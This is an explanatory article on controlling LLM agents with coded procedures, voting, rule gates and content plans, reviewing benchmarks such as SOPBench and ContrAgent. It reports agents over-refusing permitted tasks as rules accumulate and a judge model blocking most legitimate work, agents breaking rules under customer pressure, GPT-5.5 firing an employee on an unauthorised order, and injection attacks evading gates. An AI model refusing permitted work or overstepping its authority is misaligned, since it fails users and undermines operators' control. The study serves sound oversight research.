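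The fever rule for the health line, `young_baby_rule`, also cannot contain an answer prepared for one particular baby, because it refers to `age_months` and `temp_c` and its author finished it before any parent called.

### When a person writes the program

*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes the second arrangement in general terms. Ordinary code tracks what has happened and decides what comes next. Each call to the model contains only the instructions and information for one step, much as Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model answer sub-questions in separate contexts.

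Their example program answers questions such as whether the members of the band The Police could lawfully arrest people. It first selects the most relevant paragraphs from a large set, then builds an argument one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the model writes several candidates, each based on a different paragraph, and the program continues from the argument that scores best. The resulting argument was that the band's members were not police officers, so the answer was no.

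Because the steps are separate, the researchers could test each one alone. When they asked the model whether a single paragraph was relevant, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They replaced this step by ranking the paragraphs according to how probable the model rated the question after reading each one. In sets of 100 paragraphs, the relevant one ranked first 79% of the time. The loop over the paragraphs is written in Python, so it handles any number of them and never skips one.

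OPT-175B, an early open model, reached 66.4% accuracy with the search over arguments, compared with 60.1% with ordinary written reasoning. The program also gave the model paragraphs that it apparently did not have in the ordinary version, so the gain may come partly from better information. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program makes the system less flexible and that whoever writes the program must already understand the right procedure.

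### An expert procedure as a code skeleton

Qiu and colleagues apply the idea to whole workplace procedures. One of their systems, in use at Alibaba, diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Engineers used to follow a written checklist, which included taking a heap dump, a copy of the program's memory. Taking one briefly freezes the server, so they first had to stop sending it users' requests. In simplified form, the procedure could look like this:

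```python
def diagnose(server):
    if server.has_users():
        return stop("Take the server out of service first")
    dump = take_heap_dump(server)
    evidence = combine(read_dump(dump), read_logs(server))
    if not evidence:
        return stop("No usable evidence")
    cases = find_similar_cases(evidence)
    cause = ask_model("Explain the likely cause", evidence, cases)
    fix = ask_model("Suggest a fix", cause)
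    return draft_ticket(cause, fix)
```

The code calls the model twice, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a fix. The model cannot choose to take the heap dump early. An engineer reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. Qiu and colleagues report that heap dumps on live servers fell from about six a quarter to none after they added the first check. In a trial without the evidence check, the model invented a memory leak from empty data. The incident figures come from the company's own records, and there was no control group.

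The main test used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips that must satisfy the user's requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4. ReAct is the ordinary agent loop. PMC and ATLAS divide the work among several agents, and ATLAS has separate agents for managing constraints and checking the plan.

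| System | Plans that met all common-sense rules | Plans that met all user requirements | Plans that met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| PMC | 15.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| ATLAS | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Procedure in code | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The gain came entirely from the common-sense rules. The system did slightly worse than ATLAS on the users' own requirements, and Qiu and colleagues say more checks in the code would close this gap.

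The size of the advantage is uncertain because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper describes them as averages over three runs of 1,000 test tasks, but the coded procedure's scores of 35.56%, 54.44% and 38.89% do not correspond to any whole number of successes out of 3,000. They match 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, so the coded procedure may have been tested on different tasks from ATLAS. The paper also claims a 96% reduction in violations of common-sense rules, based on a count of 11 violations in 1,000 tasks, which is impossible if almost half the plans broke at least one rule.

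To test whether the code helped only because it contained more rules, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules in the other systems' prompts. On 100 tasks, the coded procedure scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0. They define the score as the average share of rules and requirements that a plan satisfied. By that definition, their main results imply about 71 for the coded procedure and 62 for ReAct, so it's unclear what the scores measure. The ranking suggests that the code itself helped, as expected, but the scores are weak evidence of how much.

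Results on other benchmarks suggest that the method suits routine tasks best. On household tasks in ALFWorld, the coded procedure succeeded in 97% of cases and ReAct in 91%. On 30 simulated science experiments, the coded procedure succeeded in 57% and ReAct in 43%, a difference of four tasks. Both systems failed at growing plants and working out genetic inheritance, where the right next step depends on discoveries that someone writing a fixed procedure cannot know in advance.

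### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the division into steps to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models that wrote out all the moves themselves failed at about eight disks.

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The code repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next call.

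To see why this works, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the wrong votes. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k + j votes to j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The first sequence has probability p^(k+j)(1 − p)^j and the second p^j(1 − p)^(k+j), so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every j, which gives:

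P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p/(1 − p), which is 99 for a model that is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99).

| Accuracy of one answer | Error rate without voting | Error rate with k = 2 | Error rate with k = 3 | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 730 | Practically zero |
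| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,802 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 998,002 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

The method needs small steps because answers must be identical to count as votes for the same option. If a model with 99.9% accuracy per move wrote 1,000 moves at a time, only 37% of its lists would be entirely correct, and most of the others would differ from one another.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a position regularly misleads the model, the votes will agree on the same wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. About one in 1,000 short answers contained a mistake, compared with about one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens. Discarding suspect answers barely lowered the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first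 two votes were both wrong.

With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The run took at least three million calls, whereas a six-line program can solve the puzzle in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether a model can execute a very long procedure reliably. They supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have found it.

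The Tower of Hanoi meets several conditions that many other tasks don't. Someone must know in advance how to divide the task, and a short description must contain everything the next step needs. A novel or a legal argument doesn't divide this way, because whether one paragraph works can depend on all the others. The answers must also be easy to compare, whereas two good replies to a worried parent rarely have the same wording. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting with k = 3 lowers its accuracy to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided into suitable steps, but they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which models also divide up the task.

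### Where errors remain

When code determines the order of the steps, the model can't skip or reorder them, but the program's author may still have divided the work badly. If the author omits a step or gets one wrong, the code repeats the mistake on every run. Writing the program exposes some mistakes in the plan. In Qiu and colleagues' records of 53 workflows, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of revision by a person and a model. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which the people responsible had to resolve before anyone could write the code. An advisory plan with the same contradiction would have run, and the model would have settled the conflict itself on each run.

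Errors can also come from the values passed from one step to the next. Suppose a mother tells the health line that her baby is ten weeks old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. If the model passes on the age as 10, `young_baby_rule` treats the baby as ten months old and returns "NEXT_RULE" instead of "URGENT_ADVICE", even though the code worked as written. A format check would accept the value, and so would a plausibility check, because many babies are ten months old. Voting would help if the model made this mistake occasionally, but not if it usually did. The operator could ask for the number and the unit separately and let code convert them, or have the system read the age back to the mother.

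In a case the author did not foresee, a coded procedure can stop and report the gap, while an agent that chooses its own steps will try something that may or may not be sensible. Qiu and colleagues' second system, which sorts crash reports from a phone app, has no procedure for one type of crash, and it flags those reports instead of letting the model guess. But the author has to program the stop. `young_baby_rule` has no input for a baby who is hard to wake, so a call about such a baby with a normal temperature moves on to the next rule. Stopping also helps only if someone is available to take over, and a parent with a sick baby cannot wait for an engineer to extend the program.

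## Operating rules in the prompt and the same rules in code

A coded procedure fixes every step in advance, but often an operator only needs certain checks to come before certain actions and can leave the rest of the conversation to the agent. For example, a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before it transfers money, and a shop's agent must get approval before it issues a refund. Organisations write such rules down in standard operating procedures. An operator can put the rules in the agent's prompt or turn them into a gate, which is code that inspects each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it.

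Unlike the task plans that programming agents receive, these rules contain prohibitions, so an agent can fail either by doing something the rules forbid or by refusing to do something they permit. A bank agent that refuses every transfer never breaks a rule, but it is useless.

### Two copies of the same rules

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which every rule is written both as prose and as code. The agent reads the prose version in its prompt, and nothing stops it from breaking the rules. A parallel program with the same tools and database contains the code version and serves as the answer key. The researchers later enlarged the test and renamed it SOPBench.

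The first version had 663 tasks in five settings: a bank, a library, a healthcare provider, an online market and a US department of motor vehicles. In each task, a customer requests one action, and the rules state what the agent must verify first. Rules can combine in four ways:

| Combination | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One condition | The vehicle has valid insurance before the agent renews it |
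| And | All conditions | The customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test before the agent schedules a driving test |
| Or | At least one condition | The customer gives the right password or the right social security number |
| Chain | All conditions, verified in a fixed order | The customer has a registered vehicle, and then the vehicle has insurance, before the agent renews the insurance |

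Combinations can also contain other combinations. The "or" rule about passwords, for example, could be one condition in a longer "and" rule.

To create test cases, the researchers switched individual conditions on and off. In one case, the customer is old enough, eligible for the driving test and asking for a valid time. In another, only the time is invalid, so the agent should refuse. GPT-4o wrote a customer request and a database to fit each case, and software ran the case to confirm the expected outcome.

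An agent passes a case only if it passes three checks:

- **Rule violations:** the program evaluates the conditions whenever the agent takes an action, and records a violation if they don't hold.
- **Final database:** the database must end up as it would have if the program had enforced the rules. An agent that wrongly refuses a transfer fails this check, because the money hasn't moved.
- **Order of verification:** the agent must have made the required checks before it acted.

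The third check catches lucky guesses. Suppose an agent transfers $200 without looking up the balance, and the account happens to contain $500. The transfer is permissible and the database is correct, but the agent would have done the same with an empty account.

### Early and recent scores

In the first release, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and the six other models that Li and colleagues ran in every setting passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. The researchers did not run o1 in the other settings because of the cost. The most common error was omitting or misplacing a verification step, and the second most common was misjudging whether the action was permissible. Models rarely got the form of the tool calls wrong.

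When a second model played a customer who kept pressing for an unauthorised action, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26%, apparently on a subset of the healthcare tasks.

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on the enlarged version, which has more than 900 cases in seven settings. The reasoning model o4-mini-high did best, and other strong models passed about 30% to 50%.

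Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, report newer results on 125 of the bank tasks. They compared three ways of giving a model the rules. The first used SOPBench's own prose. In the second, software converted the program copy of the rules into step-by-step pseudo-code, which went into the prompt in full. In the third, software tracked where the model was in the pseudo-code and showed it only the current part. The rules are advisory in all three versions, because none of them blocks the model's actions.

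| Model | Official prose | Full pseudo-code | Current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

An agent that refused every request could pass up to 69% of the 125 tasks, because refusal was the right response in 86 of them. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's improvement came from refusals. It handled 69% of the forbidden requests correctly with the official prose, 93% with the pseudo-code and 100% with only the current part, while its results on permitted requests stayed between 72% and 77%. Even with a perfect score on 86 tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

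The pseudo-code differed from the official prose in both content and format, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash either change alone produced most of the gain. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the official prose as code without changing the wording of the conditions, the model's score rose from 70.4% to 84.8%. When they rewrote the pseudo-code's content as prose, the model scored 88.0%. The official prose had left out some details in the program copy, such as the order in which to try alternatives, so some failures on SOPBench probably come from the wording of the rules rather than the model's unwillingness or inability to follow them. Adding instructions to the official prose on how to verify each condition raised the score to only 76.8%, which suggests that the organisation of the rules also mattered.

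Showing only the current part helped the two stronger models in the table and harmed the two weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, often kept checking conditions after it had completed the requested action.

The software around the model also has a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B passed 5% of all tasks in the official SOPBench results but 66% of the bank tasks in Yu and colleagues' set-up, with the same official prose rules. Differences in the task sample cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. Yu and colleagues also left out nine bank tasks that no model had passed, and confirmed that errors in the benchmark's simulator caused the failures in two of the three types of request involved. Counting all nine as failures lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best score from 92.8% to 86.6%.

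### Finishing the task and keeping the rules

Other benchmarks of operating procedures mostly measure whether the agent reaches the right result. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a similarly named test from Amazon, has more than 1,800 tasks, such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. It includes irrelevant detail in some procedures and unnecessary tools in some tasks to reflect how messy real procedures are. One real patient-registration document that the paper cites requires staff to verify insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it takes two.

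ReAct agents completed 48% of these tasks on average in the first version. In a February 2026 revision, they completed 72.4% with Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Amazon's *SOP Bench* has since grown to more than 2,000 tasks in 12 business areas. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, is a comparable benchmark with 397 test cases and 3,422 subtasks drawn from 23 business procedures.

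A correct result doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compared the two on τ²-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark's score depends only on the final database. Xiao and colleagues wrote code to check 37 of the policy rules and applied it to 4,464 recorded runs.

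Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that none of the four attempts break a rule, the figure was 0% in all three domains. Most of the drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without it, the figures for the three domains were 59%, 26% and 19%.

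The zero therefore reflects a fairly harmless habit. Other violations look more serious. In the telecom domain, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. A single compliance rate combines both kinds, so an operator needs a separate rate for each rule.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still break written rules. Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 handled the personnel department's email at a fictional university. It was told to follow the department's handbook, but it bypassed the department and fired an employee on the order of someone who had no authority to give it. This single example does not show how often newer models break such rules.

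### How a rule becomes a gate

A shop's rule might be that the agent may issue a refund only after it has received approval. In Python, a gate for this rule could be:

```python
approved = False

def record_result(tool, result):
    global approved
    if tool == "request_approval" and result == "granted":
        approved = True

def gate(tool):
    if tool == "issue_refund" and not approved:
        return "BLOCK"
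    return "ALLOW"
```

This is a finite-state machine with two states, "not approved" and "approved". Each run starts as "not approved" and moves to "approved" when the approval tool returns "granted". The machine blocks calls to the refund tool in the "not approved" state and allows everything else.

Like a hook in Claude Code, the gate runs before the proposed call, so a blocked refund never takes place. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, the agent then receives a short explanation, for example that it must check the policy first, and can try again. An operator can also configure the gate to substitute a safe action or refer the case to a person.

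The machine changes state when approval arrives, not when the agent requests it. Otherwise, an agent could request approval, be refused and issue the refund anyway. In the code above, however, a single approval unlocks any number of refunds of any size. The operator could fix this by returning the machine to "not approved" after each refund and storing the customer and amount that the approval covers. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the limit is $42 and the gate blocks a $50 refund even though approval has occurred.

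The same code can also check recorded runs. A reviewer feeds it the calls one by one and notes any refund made in the "not approved" state. The code always returns the same result for the same record, which a model judge may not do.

### Rules about the order of events

ContrAgent's rules are formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces, usually shortened to LTLf. A trace here is the sequence of the agent's actions. Ordinary logic can state that a single call is a refund or that an amount is below a limit. Temporal logic adds operators for position in the sequence: "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". The refund rule becomes:

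(no refund **until** approval) **or** (**always** no refund)

The second half is necessary because "until" requires approval to come at some point. Without the second half, a run in which the customer never wanted a refund would count as a violation. Software can convert any formula of this kind into a finite-state machine, so nobody has to program the states by hand.

The logic can express rules that a series of calls can break even when each call is acceptable on its own. Checking one call at a time would miss these violations. Xiao and colleagues give examples, including a rule that forbids changes to a customer's file after a money-laundering check and another that allows at most two transfers per session. For the transfer rule, the software counts the transfers and the formula requires the count to stay at two or less.

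Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Suppose the agent must eventually send a confirmation after every refund. It could still do so at any time before the session ends, so there is never a particular action to block. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished obligations at the end of the session and records a violation if it still doesn't comply. If the rule instead requires the confirmation to be the next action, the gate can block any other action.

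### No rules, a prompt, a judge and a gate

Xiao and colleagues compared four set-ups on SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each of the seven settings. The agent received no rules in the first set-up and had them in its prompt in the second. In the third, another language model judged each proposed call against the rules, and in the fourth, a gate did so.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly stopped | Extra time per task |
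|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Gate in code | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Prompting prevented most forbidden actions, but the agent also failed to complete more than a third of the permitted tasks. The judge stopped slightly more forbidden actions but also prevented most of the permitted ones. If half of all requests were permitted, the judge would produce the right outcome about 61% of the time, no better than giving the agent no rules. The gate stopped as many forbidden actions as the judge and barely reduced the completion of permitted tasks.

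Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the system is based on that company's software for enforcing rules on agents, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication. The design also favours the gate. Xiao and colleagues built its rules from SOPBench's own structured rule set, so the gate had nearly the same content as the answer key and was unlikely to let many violations through. The agent in the second set-up had to work from prose, and Yu and colleagues' results show that better-organised rules can raise a model's score considerably.

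A different model or different instructions might have produced a judge that blocked fewer permitted actions. The judge tested here was far too strict, and anyone who uses a model as a filter without measuring how often it blocks legitimate requests risks the same problem.

The scores are not comparable with the SOPBench pass rates above because they measure whether the agent achieved a permitted goal or avoided a forbidden one, without the separate check on the order of verification. This is presumably why an agent that never received the rules could complete 91% of the permitted tasks.

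The comparison does establish that a gate with correct rules doesn't depend on the agent's ability to follow them. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, prompting stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%, while the gate still stopped 98%. But the gate couldn't make the model more competent, and completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%.

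### Refusals as rules accumulate

Between 1 and 17 rules applied to each task. The table gives the share of permitted tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed.

| Set-up | 1–2 rules | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 93% | 82% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Rules in the prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Second model as judge | 68% | 26% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Gate in code | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |

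With one or two rules, prompting worked better than the gate because the prompted agent completed more permitted tasks and both methods stopped every forbidden one. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

Compounding errors may explain much of this decline, because an agent that wrongly decides a request breaks one rule will refuse the whole request. If the agent had a 90% chance of judging each rule correctly, it would complete 81% to 90% of permitted tasks with one or two rules, 39% to 48% with seven to nine, and 17% to 35% with 10 to 17. The real figures are close to these, except that the agent did better than predicted with five or six rules. The bins also mix tasks from different settings. The prompted agent completed only 30% of permitted tasks in the hotel setting, so part of the decline could be due to which settings have the longest rule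 lists.

In Li and colleagues' first tests, GPT-4o's pass rate held steady as the number of rules grew, while the other models' rates fell. With the official prose, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mishandled nearly a third of the requests it should have refused, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash erred mainly by refusing too often. Because models differ in these ways, operators who rely on a prompt have to measure both kinds of error for their model, and measure them again after adding rules.

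None of the four set-ups combined rules in the prompt with a gate, though that seems an obvious solution. The gate would stop most of the forbidden actions that the prompted agent still attempted, but it wouldn't reduce unnecessary refusals, because a gate can only block actions. In Xiao and colleagues' gate set-up, the agent had no rules in its prompt and learned of a rule only when the gate blocked an action. That probably explains why it refused so little.

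### What a gate cannot check

A gate can check only what the software records, usually the names of tools, the values passed to them and the results. Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks that used instructions hidden in an email or a search result. When the rules were written without knowledge of the attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Of the attacks that got past the system, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others had it write something harmful in its reply. On the telephone health line, a gate could stop the model from closing a call before the baby's age is recorded, but it could not stop the model from wrongly reassuring the mother, because that involves no tool call. Preventing that requires code that chooses what to say.

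The recorded values may also be false. If the refund tool has an `approved` field that the model fills in, a gate that reads the field works only if the model filled it in correctly. The gate above is safer because it reads the approval tool's own result, but it still can't verify that the manager looked at the case before approving the refund, or that the caller is the account holder and not a thief with the right password. Xiao and colleagues state that their system assumes the surrounding software reports events correctly.

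Missing rules are a larger problem in practice. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which agents had done something forbidden, and their rules caught 75%. The most important recorded fact was whether the requested action had succeeded, but correcting any errors in it would have raised this rate by only 0.3 points. They attribute the remaining quarter to situations that none of their rules covered. For runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules caught just 55% of 95 violations, although the gate had stopped 98% of forbidden tasks with the same model in the live test. The two tests used different samples, but the lower figure is a reason not to treat 98% as a general detection rate. For 19 of the 23 models, the rules raised false alarms on under 1% of acceptable runs.

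People can also make mistakes when they translate a rule into a formula. One of Xiao and colleagues' example rules is that an agent that has read untrusted content must get renewed confirmation before it sends anything. The formula printed beside it requires only that some confirmation come before the first message. An agent could therefore get confirmation, read a malicious web page, and then send a message without violating the formula. ContrAgent uses a language model to draft formulas from written policies and translates each one back into ordinary language for a person to review. A reviewer comparing the sentences can still miss this kind of difference, so it helps to test the formula on a few invented sequences of actions that it should reject.

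Finally, an agent may not respond sensibly when a gate blocks it. In the healthcare setting, the gate lowered completion of permitted tasks from 90% to 83%, because the agent didn't try again after being blocked, even though it was allowed to and had received an explanation. The customer then gets nothing, although only a single check was missing. Referring such cases to a person would help if the operator has the staff.

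Yu and colleagues argue against blocking more generally, because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several acceptable orders, so a rigid gate may stop a legitimate action. Their system lets every action through and flags those that lack a recorded check. The low rate of false alarms in the replayed runs suggests that well-written gates rarely stop legitimate actions on SOPBench, where the rules are unusually clear. The problem could be more common with procedures as vague as the patient-registration document. Yu and colleagues still recommend hard blocks for irreversible actions. A flag is enough for an address change that staff can undo, but it is of little use after the agent has sent money to a stranger.

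## Putting a fixed list of contents into words

A gate on tool calls cannot stop a model from giving bad advice in its reply, so the safety of the telephone health line also depends on the phrasing step. To study this step alone, suppose that code has already settled what the reply must contain and in what order, and the model only has to write it out. For the mother whose ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C, the list could have five items:

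| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Age | The baby is under three months old |
| 2. Temperature | The baby's temperature is 38.4 °C |
| 3. Action | Call 111 |
| 4. Urgency | Now |
| 5. Warning | Call 999 if the baby becomes hard to wake |

A correct message would be: "Your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. Call 111 now. If the baby becomes hard to wake, call 999."

### Planning and wording as separate jobs

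Researchers in data-to-text generation, which turns records such as database entries into prose, traditionally separated planning the contents from wording them. Later systems used a single neural network for both jobs. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, separated them again. Ordinary code made the plan, and a neural translation model turned each planned sentence into English. One of their examples has two facts:

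```text
Record:    John | birthPlace | London
           John | employer | IBM
Plan:      John → birthPlace [London] → employer [IBM]
Sentence:  John, who was born in London, works for IBM.
```

A plan that starts with London would lead to "London is the birthplace of John, who works for IBM." Two facts allow 12 such plans, and one record with five facts allowed 9,460. The code listed every possible plan and chose the one whose structure was most like those in the human-written training texts.

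Because code builds the plan, it can guarantee that every fact appears exactly once. A follow-up paper, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), therefore calls the planning stage "completely verifiable". The wording stage has no such guarantee. One of the researchers checked 440 facts in the outputs of this system and of a single network, without knowing which system had written which text:

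| Result | Plan, then wording | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Worded wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Extra facts, invented or repeated | 3 | 29 |

Crowdworkers found the two systems about equally fluent. Some of the improvement may have come from writing one sentence at a time rather than from the plan itself. The wording model mentioned every planned person, place and thing in 98.9% of sentences about familiar kinds of facts, but in only 66.7% of sentences about new kinds. When a sentence mentioned them all, their order always matched the plan.

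*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), by Narayan and colleagues, applied the idea to summaries. The model first writes an entity chain, which lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. For an article about a train crash, this might be "Leeds | Tuesday | 40". Before the model writes the summary, software can delete anything in the chain that does not occur in the article. In one set of news articles, about a third of the human reference summaries contained an entity that was not in the article, so a model trained on similar summaries will probably learn to add some too. However, the chain does not control what the model writes about each name.

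### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in the health-line message |
|---|---|
| Omission | The warning about calling 999 is missing |
| Addition | "A lukewarm bath will bring the temperature down." |
| Contradiction | "Your baby has a temperature of 37.4 °C." |
| Changed order | The message opens with the 999 warning and ends with "Call 111 now" |
| Changed strength | "It would be sensible to call 111 soon." |

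*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls statements that contradict the source data intrinsic hallucinations and statements that add to it extrinsic ones. In one of its examples, a text gives a team's record as 18–4, although the data list five losses.

The usual measure is the slot error rate, where a slot is one required item. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) defines it as:

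slot error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) / required slots

Suppose the model writes: "Your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. Call 111 now. A lukewarm bath will bring the temperature down." The model has left out the 999 warning and made up the advice about the bath, so the rate is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which reports on a competition between text-generation systems, also counts wrong values and repetitions. If the message also gave the temperature as 37.4 °C, the rate would rise to 3/5, or 60%. Repeating "Call 111 now" at the end would count as an error too, though it may help a tired parent on the phone.

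Both versions give every item the same weight, so leaving out the 999 warning counts the same as leaving out the baby's age. Neither version measures the order of the items. A change in the strength of the wording counts as an error only if the evaluator has made urgency a separate slot and treats "soon" as a wrong value.

### Keeping to a given order

*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tests whether models can use words in a specified order. In its benchmark, Ordered CommonGen, a model receives four words, such as "dog", "catch", "frisbee" and "throw", and has to write a sentence that uses them in that order. Each of 36 models received 27,648 prompts, which combined 192 sets of words, all 24 possible orders and six versions of the instruction.

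Their main measure, ordered coverage, is the share of sentences that contain all four words in the given order, in any grammatical form. A model that wrote the same correct sentence for all 24 orders of a set would score 1/24, or about 4%. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Words used, in any order | Ordered coverage | Ordered coverage without the instruction to keep the order |
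|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.9% | 74.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 66.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 89.2% | 32.7% | 16.2% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the best score of all 36. The difference between the last two columns shows that these models responded to the instruction but often failed to carry it out.

In some failures, the model left out a word. Given "number", "wear", "shirt" and "run", Llama 3.1 405B wrote about the large number on the back of a runner's shirt without using "wear". In others, the model used the most natural order instead of the one given. With one version of the instruction, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for every order of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water".

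Sakai and colleagues also showed the models a sentence pattern that works for any four words: "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model could have scored 100% by copying the pattern. Ordered coverage rose to 87.8% for Llama 3.1 405B but fell for 30 of the 36 models, which often wrote a more natural sentence instead. So an operator who needs a fixed sentence can't rely on showing the model an example of it.

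The percentages probably overstate the difficulty for the health line, because fitting four words into one sentence in an awkward order is harder than writing five items in separate sentences, and because the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Longer lists and outlines

Models miss items more often as the list or the text gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In IFScale, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them, and most of the errors were omissions. LongGenBench set requirements for particular places in a long text. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the open model Qwen2-72B met 24% of them.

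Models may also stop long before the end of an outline. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for texts in 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. A model judge still scored their content at 87% and 89%, so a high quality score does not show that a text is complete. Both models are now old.

When the items come from source documents, a model can both leave some out and add claims the documents don't support. In *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), models wrote surveys of supplied material, and software compared the surveys with a checklist. The weaker models left out many items. When they also had to follow a set structure, they left out required categories and more often made unsupported claims.

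In newer systems too, better writing does not always come with closer adherence to an outline. For *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to write a detailed plan and then the book. They report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but list better plan-following as future work.

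An operator can reduce the problem by having code loop through the outline and request one section per call, as Moryossef and colleagues did with sentences. *LongEval* (2025) tests models this way, giving them a content plan for each section and the earlier sections as context. The code can then guarantee that every section exists, but not that each section contains everything it should.

### How often current models omit or add facts

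Short lists are much easier. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open models 2,847 records with one to nine facts each and had them write a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some records were true, others contained false facts about real things, and others were fictional. Another model, Kimi K3, judged the texts. The ranges show how the share of texts with each error varied with whether the writing model took the record to be true, false or fictional.

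| Error | Two large models (about 120 billion parameters) | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
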